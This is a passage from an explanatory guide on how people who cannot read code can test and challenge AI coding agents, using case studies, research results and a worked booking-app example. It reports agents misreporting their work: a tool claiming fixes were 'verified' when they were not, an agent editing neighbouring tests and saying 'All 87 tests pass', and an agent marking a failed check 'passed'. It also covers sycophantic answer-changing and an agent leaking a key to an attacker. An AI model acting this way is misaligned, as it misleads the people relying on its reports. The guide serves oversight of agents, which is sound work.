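The most detailed record of a non-coder's testing comes from a pair of case studies about one app. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no programming background, made an app for managing school trips. She used Google AI Studio, which builds apps from written descriptions, and wrote most of the description in Romanian. Her co-author Christian Mancas, a computer engineer, added four technical requirements. The tool finished in about seven minutes and reported that the app met all the requirements and rules.

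The app looked finished. It opened with sample data that used real Romanian schools and counties and believable pupils' names. Cristina and Christian Mancas then spent more than 24 hours testing it. Cristina tested how the app behaved, and Christian looked at the database design, the queries and the backup file.

The app was supposed to accept only pupils born after 2013. The calendar control enforced this rule, but users could type any year, including a future one. A pupil's age didn't update when the date of birth was changed. In one table of trip totals, every heading was one column too far to the left because the tool had included a column of internal record numbers without a heading. The pair could also move a class trip to 2030 or to the year 1.

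Finding these faults took no knowledge of code, though some took knowledge of schools. The trip dates, for example, look wrong only to someone who knows that a class starting in autumn 2025 finishes in summer 2026. Non-coders who commission an app for their own work have an advantage over the agent, because they know what the data should look like and the agent has only the description.

*Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) reports that when the testers sent their findings back, the tool replied that every correction was "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled". But Microsoft Access couldn't open the new backup files, the reports lacked the group totals the reply had listed, and the form still accepted any typed date of birth. After the next list of complaints, the tool again reported that it had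 completed and verified everything, including a way to copy selected cells from the reports, which didn't work. After a further list, the remaining corrections were nearly all right, and a complete retest found no new faults.

Over the four rounds, the pair spent more than 56 hours testing and writing up their findings: 24 in the first round, 8 in the second, 4 in the third and 20 on the final retest. The tool worked for 3 hours and 19 minutes, so the pair spent about 17 hours for every hour it worked. By their estimate, the teacher did about 80% of the team's work.

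The most serious problem, in the part that Christian Mancas covered, was that the tool had set up every link between tables so that deleting a row also deleted all the rows that depended on it. Deleting one county would also delete its towns, schools, classes and trips, along with the pupils' enrolments. These would come to hundreds of rows in seven other tables. Nobody had asked for this, and the pair noticed it only when they tried to load an exported copy of the database into other programs. The user would have seen only the county disappear from the screen, as intended. A teacher could have caught the problem by counting the rows in the other tables before and after deleting a trial county, but she would first have needed a reason to suspect it.

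Mancas and Mancas go too far in concluding that even non-developers can obtain a bug-free app this way. They tested one app and reported on their own work, and one of them was an engineer. A retest that finds no faults doesn't prove there are none, and they left some imperfections unfixed because of a deadline. Cristina Mancas was an experienced user of Access databases who had completed a course on Google's AI tools, and few builders would spend 56 hours on testing. The cases are still good evidence that careful use can expose many faults, and that "verified" in a tool's reply can mean very little.

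### What using an app can and cannot reveal

The faults in an app differ in how a builder could find them.

| How a builder could find the fault | Examples |
|---|---|
| By using the app in the normal way | A missing box, a wrong total, shifted headings, a button that does nothing |
| By following a specific check | A message that never reaches the live table, a typed date that gets past a rule, a deletion that removes too much, records that a second user can see |
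| Not by using the app at all | A key that strangers can read, failure under many visitors, faults in rare conditions, data that people can reach without the screen |

Most of the specific checks are easy to carry out but hard to think of, so a written list can make up for much of a builder's lack of training. But a list of things to try in the app won't help with the faults in the bottom row.

For example, an app that uses other companies' services needs keys, which are long codes that work like passwords. An agent may put a secret key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. The app then works the same as if the key were safe on the server, but anyone who knows where to look can copy the key and use the service at the builder's expense.

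A builder who tries the app alone also cannot see how it behaves when other people use it at the same time. A page that loads in half a second for one person may fail when 200 people open it at once, and two customers who book the last place in the same second may both receive a confirmation.

Trial orders can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one order in 200, a builder who places 20 trial orders has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 600 orders for a 95% chance. Some faults appear only on certain dates, such as 29 February, or only when another company's service is down, and repeating the same order won't reveal them.

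The screen is also only one way to reach the data, so even a clean result from the second-account check can miss a leak.

METR (2026) disclosed an example in August. Its public website for reading agents' transcripts had exposed a way to query the database behind it. These queries could normally reach only public data, but a bug also let them return unpublished evaluation results. A visitor reading transcripts in the ordinary way would not have noticed the problem. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR has seen no sign that the attackers probing its systems at the time discovered it.

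METR's other incident began with an app that an AI had written. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server, which the researcher had deliberately put on the public internet behind a Google login. The app had a "fail-open" fault, meaning that when something went wrong with the login check, it let everyone in. It gave no warning, and the server was open for several days.

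METR suspects that the attacker found the app by looking through lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI tools. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its key to an AI company's models, and the agent's answer was enough to steal it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits that the company had given METR for free. METR didn't notice for some time because its own evaluations often cause heavy use and strange errors, and the key had no spending limit.

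If the owner had demonstrated this app, it would probably have looked perfect, since someone who is already signed in sees the same pages whether or not the login works. The owner could have found the problem by opening the app's address in a private browsing window, where they wouldn't be signed in, and looking for the login page. The check is worth repeating each time the app is published, because a later change can break a login that worked before.

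The stolen key belongs in the bottom row of the table, but its effects were visible outside the app, in the AI company's usage records. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can, and a builder can do the same with any paid service the app uses. An alert won't prevent a theft, but it can reduce three weeks of undetected use to a day or so.

Hill's *A scan of 380,000 vibe-coded apps found thousands with no authentication* reports that the security company RedAccess found about 5,000 apps without any login, or about 1.3% of those scanned. About 40% of these, or 0.5% of all the apps scanned, held sensitive data such as user information or payment details. The scan gives little information about the apps that did have a login, which may also have been faulty. *The app that looked fine and wasn't* (2026) describes an app hosted on Lovable that teachers used to set exam questions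 and students used to see their grades. Taimur Khan, an entrepreneur with a software engineering background, found 16 security faults in it and reported that it had leaked data on more than 18,000 people. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree with METR's that an app can satisfy its everyday users while strangers read its data.

Some tools, such as FlowCheck, can find faults that using the app doesn't reveal. But to check stored secrets and access to the server, a builder with no technical training generally needs a security scan or a person who can examine the app, especially if it will hold other people's personal data.

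### Whether good evidence can make people less careful

A builder who sees a clean recording or a long list of passed checks might stop checking too early. Researchers call this overreliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines partly as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. No published experiment seems to have tested it on people who can't read code and have to accept or reject an app based on an agent's artifacts. The closest experiments are on web-browsing agents and fact-checking.

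In the studies of web-browsing agents described earlier, better displays raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy, which gives some reason to worry. Experience with agents doesn't seem to protect people much either. All 12 participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues worked for a large technology company and knew such tools, yet 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an annual aquarium pass ended with a wrong answer.

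The way evidence is arranged may affect how many errors people find. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of what the agent had done, and the most with a summary organised around what the task required. The study had only 12 participants, so this result is suggestive at best. If it holds, a builder may do better to ask the agent to list each part of the request beside the result that supports it than to ask for an account of how the work went.

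A long record can look more thorough than it is. Zhang and colleagues went through 96 sessions by web agents and found that only about a quarter of the steps were needed to check the answer. The rest were page loads, failed attempts and dead ends. Most of a long log may therefore be irrelevant to the claim, so its length is no reason to trust it.

Pictures may deserve extra suspicion. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, cites earlier research in which misleading visual cues persuaded people more than errors in text did. A wrong picture paired with a wrong explanation misled them even more, but people were more likely to question the AI when the two conflicted. That research dealt with AI systems' explanations of their decisions, so it is only loosely comparable to a screenshot of an app. Still, an agent's screenshot and caption will rarely conflict, because the agent controls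 both. If the builder also has a row from the database table, they can check whether it matches the screenshot.

The most encouraging result comes from a fact-checking experiment in which people used an AI system to help decide whether claims were true. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the experiment, which is apparently the one in *Show me the evidence*. People gave most weight to the underlying evidence, whether or not the system explained itself. They also engaged with sources much more when the evidence appeared next to the AI's answer than when they were given the usual links. So people will look at evidence when it is easy to reach. But in fact-checking the evidence normally comes from someone other than the AI, whereas a coding agent often produces its own screenshots and test results. The comparison is closest for artifacts the agent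 doesn't control, such as a payment provider's dashboard.

Whether artifacts do harm also depends on what the builder would have done without them. A good screenshot helps a builder who would otherwise have accepted the agent's word, as people did in more than half of the accounts about checking that Fawzy and colleagues reviewed. But if a builder skips sending a fresh input and looking for it in the database because the screenshot looks good, they become about nine times as likely to accept a broken feature (24% instead of 2.6%, on the earlier illustrative figures).

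An artifact that covers one part of an app can also make people confident about parts it doesn't cover. A recording of a contact form saving every message is good evidence that saving works, but it gives no reason to think the app's key is safe, because the recording would look the same if the key were exposed in the page's code.

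## The procedure from request to acceptance, with one feature worked through

A builder who follows the same order for every feature doesn't have to think of each check afresh:

1. Describe the feature as things a user will see.
2. Write down the expected results before the agent starts.
3. Choose the evidence by what a failure would cost.
4. Ask for that evidence, together with a list of what the agent didn't check.
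5. Check it, then accept the feature, send it back or stop.

The following example is invented, including the times. The secretary of a village hall, who can't read code, wants an app that lets members book the hall. It must refuse double bookings, send confirmations, and show members only their own bookings. Her platform keeps separate databases for the preview and the live version. Members still book by phone, so nothing depends on the app yet.

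### Describing the feature and its results

"Add bookings and prevent double bookings" would leave the agent to decide what counts as a double booking. The secretary writes this instead:

- A member chooses a date, a start time and an end time, and presses Book. The booking appears in that member's list.
- If someone else has the hall for any part of that time, the app says so and saves nothing. A booking may start at the minute another one ends.
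- The member gets an email with the date and times. A refused attempt sends no email.
- Members see only their own bookings. A visitor who hasn't signed in sees none.

She can check every line by using the app and opening one table. The sentence about bookings that meet end to end is needed because an agent could reasonably handle them either way. For a larger feature, Anthropic suggests having Claude interview the user to find such gaps, then starting a fresh session to build from the written description. That description should state what is out of scope and end with a check of the whole feature. Planning takes time, and Anthropic advises skipping it for any change the user could describe in one sentence. A misspelt room name needs only the request "Change 'Comittee Room' to 'Committee Room'."

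The expected results come next. The preview's bookings table has 12 rows, none for Saturday 14 November. The secretary sets up two member accounts, Joan and Tariq, with email addresses she can check.

| Attempt for 14 November | Expected answer | Rows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Joan, 14:00 to 16:00 | Accepted | 13 |
| Tariq, 16:00 to 18:00 | Accepted | 14 |
| Tariq, 14:30 to 15:30 | Refused | 14 |

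She also expects one email at each address and one booking in each member's list. She chose the times to catch two possible faults. The last attempt starts half an hour after Joan's booking begins, so an app that compares only start times would wrongly accept it. It overlaps Joan's booking but not Tariq's own, so an app that checks Tariq's request only against his other bookings would also wrongly accept it.

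As with Devin's predictions, writing down the expected results in advance makes a surprise harder to explain away. The secretary gives the agent this table so it can test its work, but holds back other dates as fresh inputs in case the agent makes the feature work only for the times in the table.

### Choosing the evidence by the cost of failure

| What a failure would cost | Example | Evidence to accept the feature on |
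|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | A room name has a spelling mistake | A look at the page |
| Time and goodwill | Two parties arrive for the same slot | The builder's own attempts, with a count of the rows |
| Money | The app charges a deposit twice | The same attempts, plus a small real payment matched with the provider's live list |
| Other people's privacy | A member can read another member's details | Checks with a second account and signed out, plus a security scan or a person who can examine the access rules |

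With this order, most small changes need almost no checking, which leaves the builder time for the few that matter. But it depends on the builder correctly guessing how much harm a mistake would do, and that guess can overlook shared code. An agent that edits a part of the app where mistakes do little harm can damage another part where they do a lot. A one-minute trial booking is therefore worthwhile even after a trivial change.

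The village hall's feature belongs in two rows. A double booking would require an apology and might ruin a birthday party. Leaking members' names and movements would be worse, because the secretary couldn't take the information back. So the whole feature gets the stricter treatment before members use it.

### The request

This text works for most features. The builder replaces the words in brackets.

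> I want this feature, described as what a person using the app will see: (your list). These are the results I expect: (your attempts, with the count before and after each one). Before you write any code, ask me about anything ambiguous here. Don't change any other part of the app. If another part has to change, tell me which part and why, and wait for my answer. When you finish, try the feature in the preview the way a visitor would. For each result I listed, write "passed", "failed" or "not tested", and put the record beside it: the command with its full output, the table rows, or a screenshot. Say which version of the app the record comes from. Include the attempts that failed. Then list everything you didn't check, and any sample data, stand-ins or skipped tests that remain in the app. If you can't make something work, mark it as failed and tell me. Don't publish anything until I say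 so.

The report's layout follows a proposal by Yang and colleagues, who recommend that a claim of success include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. They haven't tested whether reports in this form change what people accept.

The list of unchecked items is a claim, and an agent can leave things out of it, so it is mainly useful alongside the records. Every result the builder asked for should appear either with a record or on the list, and a result that appears in neither place is the first thing to look at.

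The instruction to leave other parts alone is somewhat inconvenient, since the agent may have to stop and ask, but *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives a reason for it. The paper tested ten coding models on 280 series of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request built on the agent's earlier work, and hidden tests checked the work without the agent seeing the results. In one series, Claude Fable 5 had to add a function for writing out lists. It noticed two old tests failing in a neighbouring function, added a colon there to make them pass, and reported "All 87 tests pass". The old tests were out of date, and the colon broke work done for two earlier requests. For every model but one, the most common cause of failure was damage to something the request didn't concern.

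A long request also has a drawback. Anthropic warns that Claude ignores instructions when CLAUDE.md grows too long. The parts of the request that stay the same can go in that file if the file is short, but the list of results has to be written new each time. Using the full request to fix the misspelt room name would waste effort.

### A refusal message and fifteen rows

The agent asks whether members may book past midnight, gets the answer no, and starts work. Later it reports that the feature is complete. For each of the first two attempts, it gives a query and the number the query returned, 13 and then 14. It marks Tariq's clashing attempt "passed" and attaches a screenshot with the message "The hall is not free at that time." It lists two things it has not checked: whether the emails arrive, and what happens if two members book the same slot at the same moment.

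The number of rows after the clashing attempt appears in neither place, so the secretary checks that first. The table view has 15 rows. The newest is Tariq's booking for 14 November from 14:30 to 15:30, which also appears in his list when she signs in as him.

She could send the work back at once, but she finishes the other checks first because they take only a few minutes and the agent will then get one complete account. Both confirmations have arrived, and none came for the clashing attempt. Joan's list shows only her own booking. In a private browsing window, she gets the login page.

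The screenshot was genuine and showed the message, but the agent had claimed more than that, because under the written feature the app must also save nothing when it refuses a booking. The screenshot was too narrow, which is one of the five ways an artifact can mislead.

### How to challenge the agent

The secretary sends this:

> The bookings table has 15 rows, and I expected 14. The newest row is Tariq, 14 November, 14:30 to 15:30, and it appears in his list. Your screenshot shows the message but not the table. Which record supports your statement that the app refuses a double booking? Before you change anything, find out why the row is there and tell me what you found. Then fix the cause and remove that row. The other results were right, so keep them as they are. When you're done, run every check again and show me the records.

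Her own observation helps the agent most here. Cuadron and Gupta measured how much it helps to tell an agent what is wrong. When an agent had failed a request without noticing, they told it that outside verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. GPT-5.6 repaired 30.0% of its misses and Kimi K3 29.5%. When the message also named the failing tests, the figures rose to 46.4% and 46.8%. Without the test names, it took about three rounds to repair as many. After eight such rounds, more than 40% of the misses remained, and no round after the fourth raised the repair rate by more than 3 percentage points.

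A builder usually can't name a failing test. A row count and a time seem to be the nearest equivalent, since they also give the agent a fact to look up instead of a general complaint, though the researchers didn't test descriptions from people using an app. Users do this without training. Yang and colleagues quote the user with the miscounted to-do list, who asked "how did we suddenly go from 6 pending to 14?" and got a recount. Mancas and Mancas told their tool that copying worked in forms and queries but not in reports, which showed exactly where copying failed.

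Asking about the record makes the agent separate what it observed from what it concluded. Yang and colleagues suggest a version of the question for each kind of false claim. For a claim of success, the builder asks which outcome and which conditions the agent has established. For a result that may come from elsewhere, the builder asks whether the evidence comes from the named page and version. For an explanation, the builder asks what rules out the other possible causes.

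The message doesn't suggest a cause, though the secretary might suspect that the Book button sends each request twice. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such suggestions by adding a plausible but wrong remark, such as "I think the issue is in...", to existing tasks for AI agents. The original instructions stayed in place, so an agent that ignored the remark could still succeed. On a set of terminal tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. On a set of real software faults, the five models lost between 9.2% and 20.5% of their original scores. Adding an instruction to watch for misleading advice helped only partly.

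All of these suggestions were deliberately wrong, and a correct one would probably help. But a builder who can't read code has no good way to tell a correct suggestion from a wrong one. They can give the agent facts, such as what they saw, what they expected and when the feature last worked, and leave the cause to the agent.

"Are you sure?" is a poor challenge for a similar reason. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question alone made models change their answers in 4% to 11% of cases, although it contains no information. Models changed their answers in 15% to 34% of cases when the user asserted something false. So an agent that backs down may be agreeing with the builder instead of discovering a fault.

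Insisting doesn't help much either. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) had a scripted user push chat models towards a particular answer, which was wrong wherever a correct one existed. Plain repetition persuaded the models in 15.0% of conversations, emotional appeals in 13.2% and fallacious arguments in 12.9%. The difficulty of checking the answer mattered far more. Models gave way in 1.3% of conversations about simple facts and 29.7% of those about puzzles that required combining many clues. Two models were also run with maximum reasoning, and in that setting they never gave way on the puzzles. These were chat models without tools, so the rates don't carry over to coding agents, but it probably still helps to give the agent something it can easily check and let it look before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) similarly found that even a challenge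 with no information can prompt a model to correct itself if it has room to reason first.

A builder needn't be certain before raising a doubt, because an occasional mistaken complaint does little harm. Cuadron and Gupta also rejected correct work at random, and in about 98% of the resulting repair rounds, the work still passed afterwards. Rejecting one correct piece of work in ten lowered the share of series completed by at most 2 percentage points. Rejecting every other one removed most of the benefit of having a checker, so a builder who complains about everything gains little.

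### The repair and the second fault

The agent replies that it had checked only the message, not the table. The app was saving each booking before comparing it with the others, and when it found a clash, it displayed the refusal but left the row in the table. The agent changes the app to compare before saving, deletes the extra row, repeats Tariq's attempt and shows a query that returns 14.

The secretary now repeats every check, including those that passed, using a date the agent hasn't seen. The table has 14 rows, so it should have 16 after the same three attempts for 21 November.

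The app rejects the clashing booking without saving it, and the two emails arrive. But when she signs in as Joan, the list that had contained one booking now contains all 16, with everybody's names.

Repairs that cause new damage are common enough to plan for. In the BOBA experiments, sending agents back to repair their misses raised by 3 to 9 percentage points the share of series in which something that had worked stopped working. *RepoClean* (2026), which tested agents on removing obsolete code, counted 115 runs in which an agent broke previously passing tests. In 72 of those runs, the agent had also repaired something, so a builder who looked only at the repaired part would have seen progress.

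The secretary's second message is shorter:

> Double bookings are now refused and the table is right. But Joan's list shows all 16 bookings, including Tariq's. In your previous version it showed only hers. Find out what changed and tell me before you fix it. Then run every check again.

The agent finds that the comparison used to run with full access to the table. After the move, it ran with the access rights of the member making the booking, so the agent had let every member read every row. The list page displayed whatever the member could read. The agent now changes the comparison to run on the server with its own access, restores the old rule for members, and reports that both lists are correct. In a third round, for 28 November, the secretary starts with 16 rows and ends with 18.

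| Check | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bookings that don't clash | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Tariq's clashing attempt | Failed: message shown, row saved | Passed | Passed |
| Rows in the table | Failed: 15, expected 14 | Passed: 16 | Passed: 18 |
| One email for each accepted booking | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| No other member's bookings in a list | Passed | Failed: Joan sees all 16 | Passed |
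| Login page when signed out | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Repeating every check takes longer as an app grows. After each repair, Mancas and Mancas tested only the faults they had reported and any features the tool had added without being asked. Once all of those passed, they tested the whole app again. That final test took more than a third of their total time, so running it every round would have slowed them considerably. With their rule, though, damage from an early repair can go unnoticed for several rounds while the agent builds on it. A reasonable compromise is to repeat every check for the current feature and for anything that handles money or private data, and to leave the rest until the end.

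The secretary's own time adds up as follows. It leaves out the time the agent spent working, when she could do something else.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Describing the feature and the expected results | 15 |
| First round of checks | 8 |
| First challenge | 3 |
| Second round of checks | 9 |
| Second challenge | 2 |
| Third round of checks | 9 |
| Checking the live version | 6 |
| Total | 52 |

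If she had repeated only the failed check in the second round, she would have saved about seven minutes, but every member would have been able to see everyone's bookings.

### Accepting the feature

Private data needs more than a passing third round, so the secretary also asks a programmer on the hall committee to examine the access rules. She then publishes the app and repeats a short version of the checks at the live address, with one accepted booking, one refused booking, both members' lists and a look at the live table. Afterwards, she deletes the trial bookings.

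One item on the agent's list is still open. The app checks a new booking against the existing ones and then saves it, so two members who press Book in the same second might both succeed. The hall takes ten bookings a week, so she accepts this risk and writes it down. Someone selling concert tickets shouldn't accept it, and could ask for a database rule that rejects overlapping bookings and a test that sends two requests at once.

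She waits until now to ask for the next feature, which will let members cancel a booking. The BOBA results strongly support this order. On average, the ten models left a project that passed every test in only 51% of the series, although each completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests. Requests failed about twice as often when they started from a broken version as when they started from a sound one. Part of the gap arose because requests that followed a failure tended to be harder, but the same requests still failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the human developers' code.

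Once the earlier code had passed its tests, it made little difference whether a person or an agent had written it. A repaired mistake also did little lasting harm. With Claude Fable 5, the next request failed 22.7% of the time after an unrepaired mistake, 5.7% after a repaired one and 3.8% when there had been no mistake. The programming projects had thorough tests, and the difference between repaired and unrepaired mistakes may partly reflect how hard each case was. In an example from *ChainSWE* (2026), an agent answered one bug report with a script that only reproduced the bug. It then fixed the next bug correctly, but tests still failed because the earlier fix was missing.

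Checking each feature before requesting the next one slows the work, and the builder can't leave an agent to work through a long list overnight. This may not be worthwhile for a list of unrelated cosmetic changes. But bookings and cancellations use the same table, so a fault in one would very likely cause trouble in the other.

### When to go back, start again or give up

The secretary needed two challenges, each about a different fault, and both repairs worked. When repairs keep failing, she has three other options.

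Returning to an earlier version makes sense when a repair has made things worse, particularly if people are already using the app. If the second fault had reached the live version, the secretary should have restored the earlier version immediately, because an occasional double booking does less harm than a public list of who is where. In Claude Code, each message from the user creates a checkpoint, and the command "/rewind" restores the conversation, the code or both. But according to Anthropic, checkpoints record only changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools, not those it makes by running commands or using outside programs.

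This limit would have mattered in the hall's app, because the database stores the rule about who may read which rows, and the agent could have changed that rule with a command. Restoring the earlier code would then have brought back the double-booking fault and still left everyone's bookings readable. Restoring an earlier version therefore needs the same full set of checks as a repair. It also removes any good work the agent has done since, so it helps to ask the agent to commit a version each time a round of checks passes.

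Starting a fresh session suits an agent that keeps failing at the same fault. Anthropic's rule is to do this after two failed corrections, because the conversation by then is full of approaches that didn't work. It claims that a clean session with a better request almost always does better than a long one with many corrections, but gives no figures. The better request seems to be essential. When Cuadron and Gupta restarted agents in a new conversation on the same broken version without telling them about the fault, it didn't help. The new request should include the original description, the latest observation and the repairs that failed, as in this one:

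> The feature described below is partly built. When Tariq tries to book 14:30 to 15:30 on a day when Joan has 14:00 to 16:00, the app shows a refusal, but the table still gains a row. Two earlier repairs didn't fix this. Reproduce the fault first and show me the table before and after. Then explain the cause and wait for my answer before you change anything.

The drawback is that the new agent has no access to the decisions made in the old conversation, such as the rule about midnight, unless the builder has added them to the written description.

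Keeping a feature out of use is the right choice when a failure would be expensive and the builder has no check that could expose it, when a fresh session has also failed, or when a fault comes and goes and the agent can't explain it. Suppose the hall also wanted the app to collect a deposit, and one trial payment in five never reached the orders table. The secretary would ask the agent to remove the payment button from the live version, confirm on her phone that it has gone, and keep taking deposits by bank transfer. She would lose her time on the feature, but members would lose no money and the rest of the app could still open.
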